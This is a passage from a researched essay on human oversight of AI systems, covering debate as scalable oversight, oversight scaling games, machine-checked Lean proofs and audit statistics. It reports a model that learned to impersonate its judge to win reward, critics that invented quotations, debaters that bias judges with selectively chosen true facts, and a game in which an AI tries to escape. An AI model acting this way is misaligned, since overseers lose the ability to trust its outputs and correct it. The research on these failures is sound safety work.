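Supervisors who learn from an aid should check what they learn against real outcomes wherever they can. A doctor who studies an AI's readings alongside biopsy results can learn from its correct readings and its mistakes.

### Errors that trainers don't know about

Trainers can plant an error only if they know it is one. If an aid is better than the trainers, some of its errors will look right to them, so they will never include those errors in a simulator or among seeded cases. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem: researchers can't discover or teach a kind of failure that is missing from the data they examine.

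Suppose an aid makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and trainers know how to recognize 30 of them. Training raises the share of those 30 that supervisors catch from 40 to 80 percent, but supervisors still catch only 10 percent of the other 20. Tests seeded with known kinds of error will show a catch rate of 80 percent, but the rate across all 50 errors is 52 percent. Developers can use the same list of known errors to improve the aid. If they remove all 30, supervisors will catch 2 of the remaining 20, or 10 percent, while tests using the old seeded errors will still show 80 percent.

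Defenders of training can reply that it teaches people how to check as well as what to look for, and that good checking works on errors nobody has anticipated. The spacecraft experiment offers some support for this. The students who avoided the wrong repair had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings during the earlier faults, when the aid was right, compared with 49 percent for those who ordered it. They didn't need to know in advance how the aid would fail. The Go players also applied what they had learned to positions they had never seen.

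The same experiment suggests that such training may transfer poorly. Practice with missed alarms did not help students detect wrong diagnoses from the same aid an hour or two later. About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had looked at every reading they needed to prove the aid wrong and still followed its advice. The students who checked thoroughly may have been more careful or more able to begin with, so their success doesn't prove that training can make others as thorough. Patriot crews also had trouble with unfamiliar situations, and their old errors returned whenever a test departed from its script.

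The reply is most convincing where supervisors can check the aid against other evidence. Comparing the aid's diagnosis with the gauges, or its risk score with what the neighbors heard, can expose any kind of error, including one that no trainer has thought of. Where supervisors have only the same image as the aid and read it less accurately, they have no such check to practise, and training can do little to help them catch unfamiliar errors.

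Institutions could measure how well their training transfers by leaving one kind of failure out of the training and including it in the test. If supervisors catch 80 percent of the failures they rehearsed and 30 percent of the kind they didn't, 30 percent is the better estimate of how well they will handle unexpected failures.

Machines can also help trainers find errors that people would miss. Researchers trained a program to look for ways to beat the Go program KataGo, and it found that KataGo could fail to detect that one of its large groups of stones was being surrounded. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur but a far weaker player than KataGo, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games against it without a computer's help during play. In Go the final score shows that the machine made a mistake, but in medicine or policing, a program that searched for an aid's errors would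 turn up many doubtful answers, and someone would still have to judge which were mistakes.

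## Judging answers beyond the supervisor's own ability

Unlike a Go player, someone who asks an AI system to prove an open conjecture, or to show that its successor will be safe, has no final score to judge the answer by. They could not have produced the answer themselves and may not be able to check it directly. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods meant to let people judge AI systems more capable than themselves, usually with help from other AI.

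When a supervisor who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees with an AI aid, that is some evidence the aid is wrong. The problem is hardest when the supervisor can only guess. A guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so it doesn't change the odds that the AI is right. The supervisor then needs other grounds for rejecting the answer, and the AI's written reasoning is not enough because it may leave out what led to the answer.

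To test such methods, researchers need questions whose answers somebody knows. They usually use *sandwiching*, in which a non-expert judge works with an AI system that can do the task, and the judge's final answer is checked against the experts' answer. Sandwiching can't reproduce the most important case, in which no expert knows the answer either.

### How a debate narrows a claim

The best-studied method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a less capable judge decides between them.

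Suppose an AI system adds up 1,000 invoices and reports a total, and a second system disputes it. The judge has no time to add up the invoices, so they ask both systems for separate totals for the first 500 and the last 500. Since the systems disagree about the whole, they must disagree about at least one half. The judge picks that half and asks for totals for each half of it. After ten rounds the systems disagree about a single invoice, and the judge reads it.

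A dishonest system has to defend false figures for smaller and smaller sums until it reaches one that anybody can check, while an honest system can give the true figure every time. Supporters of debate therefore expect lies to be harder to defend than to refute.

Most questions don't divide so neatly. One experimental debate in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The first debater had to argue that the government banned supersonic passenger flights and so held back an existing market. The second had to argue that the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest when such flights proved unworkable.

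Few people know enough about aviation policy to choose between these answers. The first debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. The second maintained that nobody had built a reliable supersonic airliner, and that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. The dispute then depends largely on whether a supersonic airliner ever carried paying passengers, which many judges will remember and the rest could look up in a minute.

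A careful judge might also notice that the first debater, who was on the winning side, dated the ban to 1973, three years before Concorde entered service. The ban could hardly have constrained a "functioning market" at that time. The researchers wrote the competing statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

### People who judged debates

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments, with 507 participants in all, on scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Participants chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again, without looking anything up. In one experiment they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In another they questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether or not it was true.

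| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence (0 to 100) | Rose from 58 to 68 | Rose from 57 to 73 |

Among people who were right to begin with, the adviser talked 44 percent out of their answer, while the debate did this to only 11 percent. The debate didn't correct a larger share of mistakes than the adviser did, though. People who had spoken to the adviser gained the most confidence, although they had become no more accurate.

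The debate's result is less impressive than a gain of 16 points suggests. The group started well below the 50 percent that guessing would give, and with 92 people, the margin of error around the final 57.6 percent runs from about 47 to 68. Judges who start out better informed might not gain at all. If a debate always corrected 35 percent of wrong answers and spoiled 11 percent of right ones, it would lower the accuracy of any judge who was already right more than about 77 percent of the time. (The second rate rests on only four people, so that threshold is very rough.)

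The adviser was also unusual in arguing for false statements as readily as for true ones, so a judge who always believed it would have been right about half the time. If an aid is right 95 percent of the time, a judge would do far better by always believing it than by deciding through debate. Debate makes most sense when nobody knows how far to trust the AI, perhaps because it may be trying to mislead. Developers might also use judges' verdicts to train the AI.

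Verdicts were more accurate when only confident judges were counted and when several judges' votes were combined. Among people who had read a debate, including some from the group experiments, 61 percent were right afterwards. Among those who rated their confidence at 75 or more, 74 percent were right. The researchers also sorted judges of the same debate into groups of three and counted their votes, giving more weight to confident judges. Accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

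### Weaker AI judges

AI judges are cheaper than people and don't tire, so developers would like to use them to supervise stronger models. In tests by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8 to 90.4 percent after it read the debates. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which could be chance, and that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The larger models probably already contained many of the facts, so the debates gave them little new information.

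In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming and logic puzzles, a critic commented on each solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The critic could agree with the solution, so the setup never required arguing for something false. Seeing the critic's comments as well as the solver's input raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairings and made no difference in the other two.

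In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting them. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges did much less checking of their own once they had a critic's input. It is a well-supported guess that these two conditions explain the success, but there were only five pairings, and the successful ones also involved the most capable models.

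An objection, like an aid's explanation, helps only if the judge can check it, for example by running the program on an input that the critic says will break it. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

This may also explain why earlier debate experiments disagreed. Debate tended to help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see, and helped less when the judge could read the text. Some of the gain apparently came from giving the judge evidence rather than helping the judge weigh it. Seeing arguments for several answers is not enough by itself. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who chose from Sonnet's list caught fewer of its errors than unaided raters did.

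### Training a model with a critic

Developers often train a model by having another model judge its answers and rewarding those the judge accepts. The trained model tends to learn to exploit any weakness in the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. The researchers trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as judge. They had the correct answers, which the judge never saw, so they could tell when its verdicts were wrong.

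Without a critic, the model learned to write comments as if it were the judge, saying that its solution had passed. It did this in about 90 percent of cases before training was a third complete. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

In the debate version, a copy of the model criticized each solution and received whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. The judge's verdicts then stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly. The critic therefore closed 45 percent of the gap, though that was only about 2 points. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because developers without known answers can't tell when a model has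 passed its peak and so don't know when to stop training.

In early trials, the critic learned to write at great length and won almost every debate, because long objections swayed the judge. The researchers also had to limit critics to 150 words, which could stop them from explaining a subtle error. They think training by debate will produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers impose a limit like this.

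Even with the limit, critics instructed to confirm correct solutions rarely did so by the end of training, because objecting earned more reward. If a critic objects to every solution, the judge can't treat the fact that it objected as evidence and has to check the content of the objection. When the researchers weakened the judge so that it could hardly solve problems itself, critics invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply made up for much of this.

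No people took part, and every problem had a definite answer. Kenton and colleagues think the most important open question is whether the benefits carry over to questions without definite answers.

### A growing gap

AI systems keep improving and human judges mostly don't, so a supervision method has to keep working as the gap between them widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how success changes with the gap by having language models of different abilities play four games against each other. They rated the models' general ability with Elo scores, a system from chess, based on how often users prefer one model's answers to another's. A 400-point gap means the stronger model should win about 10 out of 11 comparisons.

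| Game | The overseer's task | Success across a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the true answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

These figures assume a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks a stronger one still. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. If five independent steps each succeed 90 percent of the time, all five succeed only 59 percent of the time. Success rates fell further when the system at the end of the chain was stronger.

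The exact percentages don't predict how often people would succeed, because the models date from early 2025, the hidden functions were often obvious to people, and role-playing an escape is very different from escaping. The differences between games are more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In the programming game, the attackers gained more from general ability than the overseers did. Institutions may therefore be able to choose tasks that favor the overseer, though they can't choose what an AI system might do wrong.

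### Exploiting the judge

Debate assumes that the better-supported side usually wins, but judges also respond to things other than the evidence. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) wrote debates about four detective stories, in which one AI accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. They then rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, use jargon, contain logical fallacies or keep returning to an early impression, without changing the facts of the story. Each of 369 participants judged one debate.

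The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (margin of error 2.9 to 14.2) toward whichever side used it. It helped false accusations as well as true ones. Only 30 percent of participants could say afterwards which side had used such tactics. Of those who could, 48 percent had sided with it, compared with 63 percent of those who could not.

Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the rhetoric in ordinary debates may be less effective. But they also told the debaters which tactics to use, and a model trained against human judges for months might find better ones.

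Judges were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this difference, because each story had a fixed order. The side accusing the culprit spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, and the first two stories may have been easier.

Defenders of debate can reply that better rules would remove some of these weaknesses. Carro and colleagues had both sides write at the same time and limited them to 100 words a turn. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges a checklist that covers the evidence and the logic before they decide. In their experiment, people who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who cited things like motive. The physical evidence may have led them to the culprit, or people who are better at solving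 cases may be more likely to look for it. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to look for physical evidence would help.

Rules against long speeches and bad logic don't stop a debater from choosing which true things to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can win honestly and still use the debate for another purpose. For example, an AI could take part in hundreds of debates about whether a scan shows a tumor, always arguing for the correct answer but choosing, whenever it can, evidence that makes a human radiologist look careless. The judge would reach the right verdict every time but gradually come to distrust radiologists, even though none of the debates was about whether to trust them.

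In their mathematical version, a debater reports a long series of probabilities, and an opponent can challenge any that are too far from the truth. Small distortions pass because the judge can only estimate each true value from a sample, but the information they carry adds up over the rounds.

As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues have the opponent look for distortions that persist across several rounds. Suppose a debater reports 52 percent whenever the truth is 50. A judge who takes 100 samples in one round has a margin of error of about 10 points and can't detect the 2-point difference. Pooling 25 rounds reduces the margin to about 2 points, just enough to notice it. The remedy requires more work from the judge, and a debater could still vary the direction of its distortions. The analysis also measures what a transcript reveals rather than what a human reader would believe, so it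 shows that the problem is possible but not how serious it is.

### When experts disagree about the last step

The invoice debate ends with a fact that anyone can check. When a debate instead ends with a question on which experts disagree, the judge has narrowed the dispute but cannot settle it.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in research on whether AI systems will behave as their developers intend. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, from "fuzzy" ones, which have no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people can recognize a picture of a bus even though they can't define exactly what makes it one. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

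One example is deciding what a safety test shows. Developers can't safely release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they test something else, such as whether it tells the truth in a laboratory. Someone then has to judge how well the result predicts the system's behavior after release.

Supervisors can also make mistakes when they combine evidence. Suppose that five safety tests would each wrongly clear a dangerous system 10 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five would clear it once in 100,000 times. If all five depend on the same mistaken assumption, they could all clear it once in 10 times. A supervisor who wrongly assumed independence could then underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000, even if each test report was accurate. Splitting the question into parts doesn't help, because the mistake is in how the results are combined.

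Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect those in AI-produced research to be harder to catch, partly because training on human approval removes only the errors that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. And if copies of one model do most of the research, they will tend to make the same errors.

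Science usually recovers from bad judgement because later experiments expose it. For example, physicists believed for decades that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, but gave up the idea after experiments and a better theory contradicted it. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that a wrong conclusion about a dangerous AI system may lead to its release before anyone finds the mistake.

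Debate can still help with such questions. A judge who learns that a safety claim depends on one disputed assumption knows what to investigate next, and can refuse to approve the system in the meantime. That is a reasonable response to uncertainty, but it requires an institution that accepts "we don't know" as a verdict.

### Proofs that a machine can check

Supervisors can get much stronger help in mathematics. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language in which every definition and step is exact. A program then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. If a line has a minus sign where it should have a plus, the next line won't follow, and the program rejects the proof.

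AI systems can now write such proofs. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes a system from the company Axiom that takes a problem in ordinary language, translates it into Lean and looks for a proof, while a separate checker verifies every step. The checker is far simpler than the AI, and flattery, fatigue and jargon don't affect it. It therefore gives a person who could never have found the proof independent grounds for accepting it. That person's weaknesses have no effect on whether the proof is valid, whereas a judge's weaknesses matter at every step of a debate.

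On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics. OpenAI has since withdrawn three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error.

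Only three errors have been found among the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, but others may have gone unnoticed. Checking the remaining manuscripts means reading them, and few people can follow research in any one of these fields.

A manuscript with Lean code needs a reader to check that the code states the manuscript's theorem, because Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement written in the code. theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mastodon, quotes Xena's count that of 290 results with Lean code, about 38, or 13 percent, have code that doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. OpenAI never said that the code stated it. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a lesser result, Corollary 5.4. Every proof in the code was valid, but anyone who took "checked in Lean" to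 cover the manuscript's main result would have been mistaken.

A statement can also look right but not mean what was intended. Suppose a company wants proof that a program sorts lists correctly, and an AI proves that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, because it doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, a theorem whose assumptions can't all be true together is valid but applies to no actual case. Zhang and colleagues point out the same risk when an AI turns an informal argument into a formal one.

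Xena recommends testing AI-written Lean code before trusting it, and reports that in many cases, including OpenAI's release, nobody has yet done this systematically. A reader should check, for example, whether the code assumes anything without proving it, and a program can list these assumptions. Lean's checker has also had a bug that could let a false proof through. A second, separately written checker protects against this because the two are unlikely to have the same bug.

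People still have to decide whether the formal statement matches what they meant. This is usually much less work than checking the proof, since a theorem with a hundred-page proof may take only a few lines to state. It can still be difficult, because those lines may depend on definitions that depend on other definitions. Whoever asked the question is often the best person to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model verify their own papers, and they know what they meant to prove.

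Answers are harder to judge when AI systems write the questions, the definitions and the proofs. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's new strength at formal proof but warn that a rushed attempt to formalize everything would probably do lasting damage. A slightly wrong definition would affect every theorem later built on it, and the proof checker would still accept all of those theorems.

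Institutions can train and measure reviewers' skill at reading statements. They could give reviewers pairs of informal and formal statements, some with seeded mismatches, and count how many mismatches the reviewers catch. A trainer can create a mismatch by deleting a condition from a correct statement. Unlike seeding an error in an aid's forecasts, this doesn't require the trainer to be better than the aid at the original task.

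Formal proof covers only what someone can state exactly, which excludes most of what police officers, doctors and air defense crews have to judge. Even where it applies, its value depends on which statement is proved. Even if engineers had proved that Patriot's software would never fire on an aircraft that answered its coded challenge correctly, the Tornado's crew would still have died, because the aircraft's transponder was broken.

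## Supervising the system instead of each decision

When supervisors can neither get a formal proof that a decision is right nor judge it reliably themselves, their institution can ask them to supervise the aid as a whole. This is roughly the higher level at which Bainbridge thought people could still judge a computer that makes better decisions than they do. The supervisors choose which cases the aid may handle, set the confidence level it must reach before it acts, audit samples of its work, watch for changed conditions, and can suspend it.

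People who oversee an aid may prefer supervising the system to checking every decision. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave 12 people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, which left about 15 seconds for each, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They were happier looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline marks, but the workshop was too small to show which approach catches more errors.

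### What each job requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor many outputs and change the system. One of its examples is a hospital tool that checks head scans for bleeding. Radiologists use the tool on each patient. A senior radiologist audits decisions, a safety officer monitors the tool for declining performance, and developers retrain it if necessary.

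Before any of this, someone has to decide which scans the tool may handle. They need the tool's record on each kind of case and an idea of how much harm a mistake would do. They also need to know the work well enough to ask about cases the record might not cover, such as children or patients who have had brain surgery.

In 2018, New Zealand's public accident insurer designed claims software that could accept a simple claim but could not decline one. Staff handled every claim the software did not accept. The insurer receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. A mistake by the software might cost the insurer money, but it could not deny an injured person treatment.

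The insurer also had to set the score at which the software would accept a claim. A lower threshold saves staff time but means paying more bad claims. To choose a threshold, the insurer needs the error rates at each one, which engineers can supply, and a judgement of how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Deciding whether a veto on missile launches is worthwhile requires the same kind of judgement. Because it depends on values, the institution's leaders and the people affected should have a say in it, and they don't need to be better than the aid at deciding individual cases to do so.

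Supervisors can start watching for changed conditions without knowing any right answers. Suppose the tool usually flags 100 of every 1,000 head scans, then one month flags 150 of 1,000. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 120. An icy month may have brought in more head injuries, or the hospital may have installed a new scanner whose images the tool misreads. A statistician who notices the increase would need someone who knows the hospital to explain it. The tool could also get worse while the number stays steady, by missing more real bleeds and raising more false alarms.

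Whoever can suspend the aid needs to know what would happen without it. If the aid's error rate rises from 1 to 2 percent, and the radiologists who would replace it are wrong 5 percent of the time, suspending it would more than double the errors. The hospital would do better to withdraw the aid only from the cases where it has got worse. If the aid's error rate rises to 10 percent, the hospital should suspend it, provided that enough radiologists are left to do the work. A hospital that receives 400 scans a day and has staff to read 100 would, without the aid, add 300 scans to its backlog every day.

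The person also has to be willing to use the power to intervene. Faas and colleagues cite a theory that an effective overseer needs the means to intervene, enough knowledge to see when, self-control, and the right motives. A manager who has promised savings from the aid may have the first three and still keep it running.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose the tool has been wrong in 1 percent of cases, and the hospital wants to find out whether the rate has risen to 2 percent. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real rise (statisticians call this 80 percent *power*). The standard formula for the number of cases is:

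n = [1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 0.842 × √(0.02 × 0.98)]² ÷ (0.02 − 0.01)² ≈ 792

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5 percent risk and the 80 percent power. So the hospital needs about 800 randomly chosen cases with known answers. The tool would get about 8 of them wrong if it had not changed and about 16 if its error rate had doubled. If the hospital raised the alarm at 13 or more errors, it would have a false alarm about 6 percent of the time and detect a real doubling about 81 percent of the time.

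At five minutes a case, one audit takes about 67 hours. Four audits a year take 267 hours, whereas spending one minute on each of 100,000 cases would take nearly 1,700. But audits need more cases as aids become more accurate. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 8,000 cases. Frequent audits also raise more false alarms. If the hospital ran an audit every month, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm each time, it would have a 46 percent chance of at least one in a year.

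An overall error rate can hide a serious failure. Suppose 5 percent of the scans are of children, and the tool's error rate on them jumps from 1 to 20 percent. The overall rate rises only to 1.95 percent, and an audit of 800 cases could miss the change. But about 40 of those cases would be children's scans, with about 8 errors among them instead of the usual none or one. An auditor who checked children's scans separately would notice the problem immediately.

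All of this assumes that somebody knows the right answers. Sometimes later events reveal them. Tomorrow's weather shows whether today's forecast was right, and a later scan or an operation may settle whether a patient was bleeding. Otherwise the hospital has to rely on an auditor's reading, made without seeing the tool's answer, and the auditor also makes mistakes. The table shows how much these mistakes matter for a yes-or-no question if they are independent of the tool's errors.

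| Auditor's accuracy | Disagreement when the tool errs in 1% of cases | Disagreement when it errs in 2% | Cases needed to detect the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 800 |
| 99% | 2.0% | 3.0% | 1,400 |
| 95% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 4,400 |
| 80% | 20.6% | 21.2% | 28,000 |

An auditor who is right 80 percent of the time is nearly useless for this purpose, because almost all of the auditor's disagreements with the system are the auditor's own mistakes. A panel of nine such auditors could do better. Its majority would be right 98 percent of the time if their errors were independent, but errors on the same scan seldom are.

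Auditing therefore lets an institution employ fewer experts, but they have to be very good. A hospital might replace the routine work of 40 radiologists with a tool and four auditors. If it audits 800 scans every three months, each auditor reads 800 a year without the tool's help, which gives them some practice. But the hospital still has to replace the auditors when they retire, and the routine work that used to train senior radiologists is gone.

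### Whether to stop checking individual decisions

Zerilli and colleagues (2019) argue that human checking is most dangerous when an aid is good but imperfect. People stay alert with a poor aid because they expect it to fail, and a nearly perfect aid makes few mistakes for them to catch. With an aid in between, they relax even though it still makes plenty of mistakes.

Suppose an aid is wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and an alert supervisor catches 90 percent of its errors, so 10 get through. If the aid improves to 30 errors but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20 percent of them, 24 get through. If the aid improves further, to one error, no more than one can get through even if nobody checks.

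For high-stakes work, Zerilli and colleagues would generally keep aids out of this middle range. They would divide a job into parts, give the aid only the parts it does extremely well, and leave people with real work of their own. They would often stop people from interfering with the aid's parts. They admire the New Zealand insurer's software because it divides the work this way.

The argument wrongly treats "near perfect" and "better than human" as the same standard. Zerilli and colleagues include software that predicts court rulings among the systems they consider good enough, and mention a program that predicted US Supreme Court decisions with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a group of legal experts. That program was still wrong a quarter of the time. If its errors were independent of the experts' errors, the experts would be right and the program wrong in 15 percent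 of cases. A supervisor would therefore have much more to correct than with an automatic gearbox, which nobody needs to supervise.

Zerilli and colleagues could answer that an aid's correctable mistakes don't justify having a supervisor who can't identify them. The arithmetic of overrides supports that answer, but an institution can know whether it applies to its supervisors only by measuring their performance and the aid's, and by repeating the measurements when conditions change.

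Green (2021) gives a different argument against checking each decision in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on human oversight with little evidence that people can provide it. Such policies can make a bad system look acceptable, and they let leaders take credit for an algorithm when it works and blame its operators when it fails.

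In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief himself said the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the leaders and companies that put such a system into use were most responsible.

Some official guidance warns that a decision counts as fully automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. This gives supervisors a reason to override the algorithm even when it is right. Green argues that if an agency trusts an algorithm only when people frequently override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

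Green proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before adopting it. They would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the algorithm is trustworthy, and that any human oversight works in tests, first with ordinary people and then with the staff who will do the job. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, and the agency would keep monitoring the algorithm after adoption. Where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let it decide mostly or entirely alone. Where discretion matters, people would decide alone unless rigorous research showed that the algorithm helped.

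The best reply to Green is that this evidence is hard to gather and waiting for it may do harm. Suppose a supervisor corrects 4 of an aid's errors per 1,000 cases and changes 1 correct answer to a wrong one. With the same 5 percent risk and 80 percent power, an agency would need about 3,400 cases with known answers to show that the supervisor helps. Seeded errors would shorten the test but might not resemble real ones. While the agency gathers evidence, Green's default leaves many decisions to people alone, who may be making more mistakes than the algorithm would. This drawback is serious in medicine, but less so where the algorithm's accuracy is in doubt, as in Detroit.

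One argument for reviewing each decision is that it could prevent rare catastrophes. The EDPS says real-time oversight may be the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before a decision takes effect. An audit comes too late to do that and may miss the problem. If an aid makes one catastrophic mistake in 10,000 cases, an audit of 800 cases has about an 8 percent chance of including one.

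But a person who glances at all 10,000 cases may not recognize the catastrophe either. An institution could instead reserve individual review for the decisions that would do the most harm if wrong. A supervisor who spends one minute on each of 4,000 cases could spend 100 minutes on each of the 40 most dangerous, long enough to look for evidence that the aid didn't have. This works only if someone can identify the dangerous cases in advance, and it doesn't help an air defense crew with a minute to decide.

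Accountability is another reason to keep a person in each decision, since a named official can be made to explain it. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, Goldenfein doubts that the law is clear about this person's role, and distinguishes rules that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, a system operator or an input to a supply chain. Each distributes responsibility differently. Goldenfein also writes that studies consistently show no improvement in performance from human oversight. That is too strong, because weather forecasters have improved on some of their guidance, but it is a fair warning against assuming a benefit. An official who could not have known that the aid was wrong can sign for its decision without being able to explain it, while the leader who chose the aid can at least explain that choice.

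The argument from dignity doesn't depend on accuracy. Green criticizes oversight rules but accepts that some decisions require a person to weigh an individual's circumstances, and cites research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanizing. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to consider their case even if a formula predicts reoffending better, and sentencing also involves more than prediction.

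But a quick approval doesn't give anyone that consideration. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score called COMPAS as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it may never change a sentence. People might get more respect from a hearing with an official who has time to listen and the authority to change the result. They may also have information that the aid lacks, such as that it has confused them with someone else. A hearing can therefore provide independent grounds as well as dignity, but it won't help people who don't know that an algorithm was involved or can't afford to appeal.

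### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act still relies mostly on competent individual supervisors. Article 14 requires "high-risk" systems to be designed so that supervisors can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system safely, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The design must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, though warnings alone have done little to prevent that bias in experiments. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign supervision to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them, as *EU AI Act Human Oversight* explains.

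Neither article applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies that follow official technical standards will be presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard existed, on quality management.

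The Act is strictest about biometric identification, where, with some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirms 10 percent of false matches and their errors are independent, 1 percent will get past both. Two people who compare the same poor photographs will let more through.

The Act doesn't specify what to do when the supervisor is less accurate than the system. A hospital could appoint a radiologist who is right 80 percent of the time to oversee a tool that is right 95 percent of the time, and neither article settles whether that radiologist has the necessary competence. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion piece from July 2026, argues that the Act assumes a stable relationship between human competence and machine capability. It proposes asking whether supervisors could still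 do the job without the AI. That would expose deskilling, but a radiologist who can still read scans unaided may have no way to recognize the tool's mistakes.

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders also exercise judgement when they decide where, when and how to use a weapon, so a person doesn't have to approve every shot. The directive is therefore closer than the AI Act to supervision of the whole system. It requires realistic testing, and training that teaches operators what the system can and can't do. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that those who use such weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

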